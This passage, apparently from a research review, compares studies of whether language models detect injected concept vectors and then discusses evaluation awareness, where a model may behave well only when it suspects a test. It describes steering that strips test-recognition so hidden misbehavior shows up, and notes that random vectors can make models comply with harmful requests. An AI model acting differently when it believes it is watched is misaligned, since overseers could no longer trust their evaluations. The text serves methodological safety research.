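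*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B detect injections specifically or anything unusual. In an added condition, the researchers told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, without injecting anything. Both models had distinguished injections from normal trials, but they often reported an injection in this condition too. When they could also report a manipulated prompt, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly reported no intervention. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues object that a manipulated prompt also changes a model's activations, so the models may have noticed the change and mistaken its source.

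Zou and colleagues regard their negative result as evidence against a generic detector of unusual states. A model with such a detector might be expected to report random vectors as well. They also replaced one of the ten words with an unrelated word, without adding a vector, and the models located the unrelated word at most 11.13% of the time.

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) suggest how a model could detect some injected directions but not others, and still fail to identify the injected concept. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, they traced detection in Gemma-3-27B to a group of features that normally support the answer "no". Injected concepts activate many different features in earlier layers, and these suppress the same "no" features in later layers. Because this suppression is shared across concepts, it may carry little information about which one was injected. A random vector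 might activate too few of the earlier features to suppress the "no" features.

Their experiments are also evidence against a simple tilt toward "yes". They steered with the difference between two concept vectors and then with its negative. If detection depended on one direction that favors "yes", at most one of the two could trigger it. For pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, both vectors triggered detection in 23.3% of cases. Detection rates for single concepts varied greatly. Of 500 concepts, 55 had a rate of at least 90% and 63 a rate of zero. Random vectors may also vary widely, so a few draws may not be enough for a control.

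### Why the studies disagree

Model size is one possible reason. Hahami and colleagues studied an 8-billion-parameter model and suggest that the tilt may not arise in models as large as Claude. But small models do carry information about the injection. When they were asked which of five sentences contained the injected thought, Llama-8B was right about 88% of the time at its best layer and strength, and Llama-3B about 65%, where chance was 20%. A uniform tilt cannot produce these results, since it favors no sentence over another. Size may therefore have more effect on whether a yes-or-no question reveals the information than on whether the model carries it.

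The wording of the question can affect whether a model correctly reports an injection more than the model's size does. Singh and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues got 88.6% accuracy from the same model with their explanatory text, weighting injected and normal trials equally. But the text lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, mainly because the model reported injections in 97% of normal trials. Lindsey's results also changed with the wording. When he asked Claude Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the rate of "yes" from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept.

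Injection strength is hard to compare across these studies. In Claude, a strength of 2 multiplies a concept vector of unstated length. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a strength of 20 applies over 22 layers. Zou and colleagues define strength as a multiple of the activation's norm at one word. *Did I See It or Think It?* notes that concept vectors in Gemma-3-27B grow about twentyfold between layers 21 and 41, so equal coefficients are not comparable across layers even within one model. None of the random-vector comparisons described here matched vectors by off-target KL, so the random vectors may have disturbed the models less than the concept vectors did.

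Training affects the rate of false reports as well as detection. Before Gemma-3-27B was trained to act as an assistant, it reported injections in 42.3% of trials without one and about as often in trials with one. Macar and colleagues also compared versions of OLMo-3.1-32B from successive stages of training. The model began to report injections more often in trials with an injection than in trials without one only after it was trained on pairs of better and worse answers.

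Training can also suppress reports. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusals from Gemma, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%. In a related test on five models, removing a random direction of matched size produced no gain at most settings. This control randomized the removed direction but not the injected one, so it shows that refusals suppress the reports but not that the reports are specific to concepts.

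Hahami and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to identify which of ten sentences had received an injection. Training with concept vectors raised its average accuracy from 9.6% to 60.6%, but training with random vectors raised it only to 14.9%. It may therefore be hard to train a model to report random vectors, at least one this small.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, complicates safety tests because a model may behave well only when it expects an evaluation. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues describe steering as a commonly proposed remedy. Researchers subtract a vector that represents being tested, then check whether the model mentions testing less often and whether it misbehaves more.

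A random control needs to measure both how often the model mentions testing and how often it misbehaves. Suppose a model mentions testing in 60 of 100 conversations and misbehaves in 5. After the researcher subtracts the evaluation vector, it mentions testing in 10 and misbehaves in 15. Whether this suggests that awareness of the test had been preventing misbehavior depends on how random vectors of the same norm affect the two rates.

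| Condition | Mentions testing | Misbehaves |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 60 | 5 |
| Evaluation vector subtracted | 10 | 15 |
| Random vectors, first possibility | 57 | 5 |
| Random vectors, second possibility | 57 | 14 |

With the first result, the vector's direction matters for both outcomes. With the second, it matters for mentions of testing, but the disturbance could account for nearly all of the extra misbehavior. A researcher who scored the random vectors only on mentions of testing would see 57 in both cases and could not tell them apart. The second result is realistic, since *The Rogue Scalpel* found that random vectors can make models comply with harmful requests.

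Without a random-direction control, a study can still show that the model misbehaves more when steered this way, which is useful as a stress test. But the result does not show how the model would behave if the only change were that it failed to recognize the test.

Even if the evaluation vector clearly outperforms random vectors, that doesn't establish what it represents. Steering with it may suppress words about testing without affecting whether the model recognizes a test, or it may directly make the model less cautious. The similar effects of sycophancy and scheming features in GPT-OSS-20b suggest that vectors for other concepts would be a stricter control.

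Researchers can also use control questions here by asking the steered model to sort conversations into tests and ordinary use, including many that really are ordinary. If the vector removes the model's ability to recognize tests, the model should confuse the two kinds. If it calls every conversation ordinary, it may have become biased toward that answer, like the bias toward "yes" in Llama-3.1-8B. Comparing its log-odds for the two kinds of conversation would show whether it still distinguishes them.

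A model that detects the evaluation vector could also infer that researchers are experimenting on it, which would work against the purpose of subtracting the vector. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues warn against assuming that models cannot notice changes to their activations. Random vectors would not reproduce this problem if models report concept vectors but not random ones, as in Zou and colleagues' experiments. A better control for the effect of noticing the steering would be a concept vector that is unrelated to testing and that the model detects about as often as the evaluation vector.
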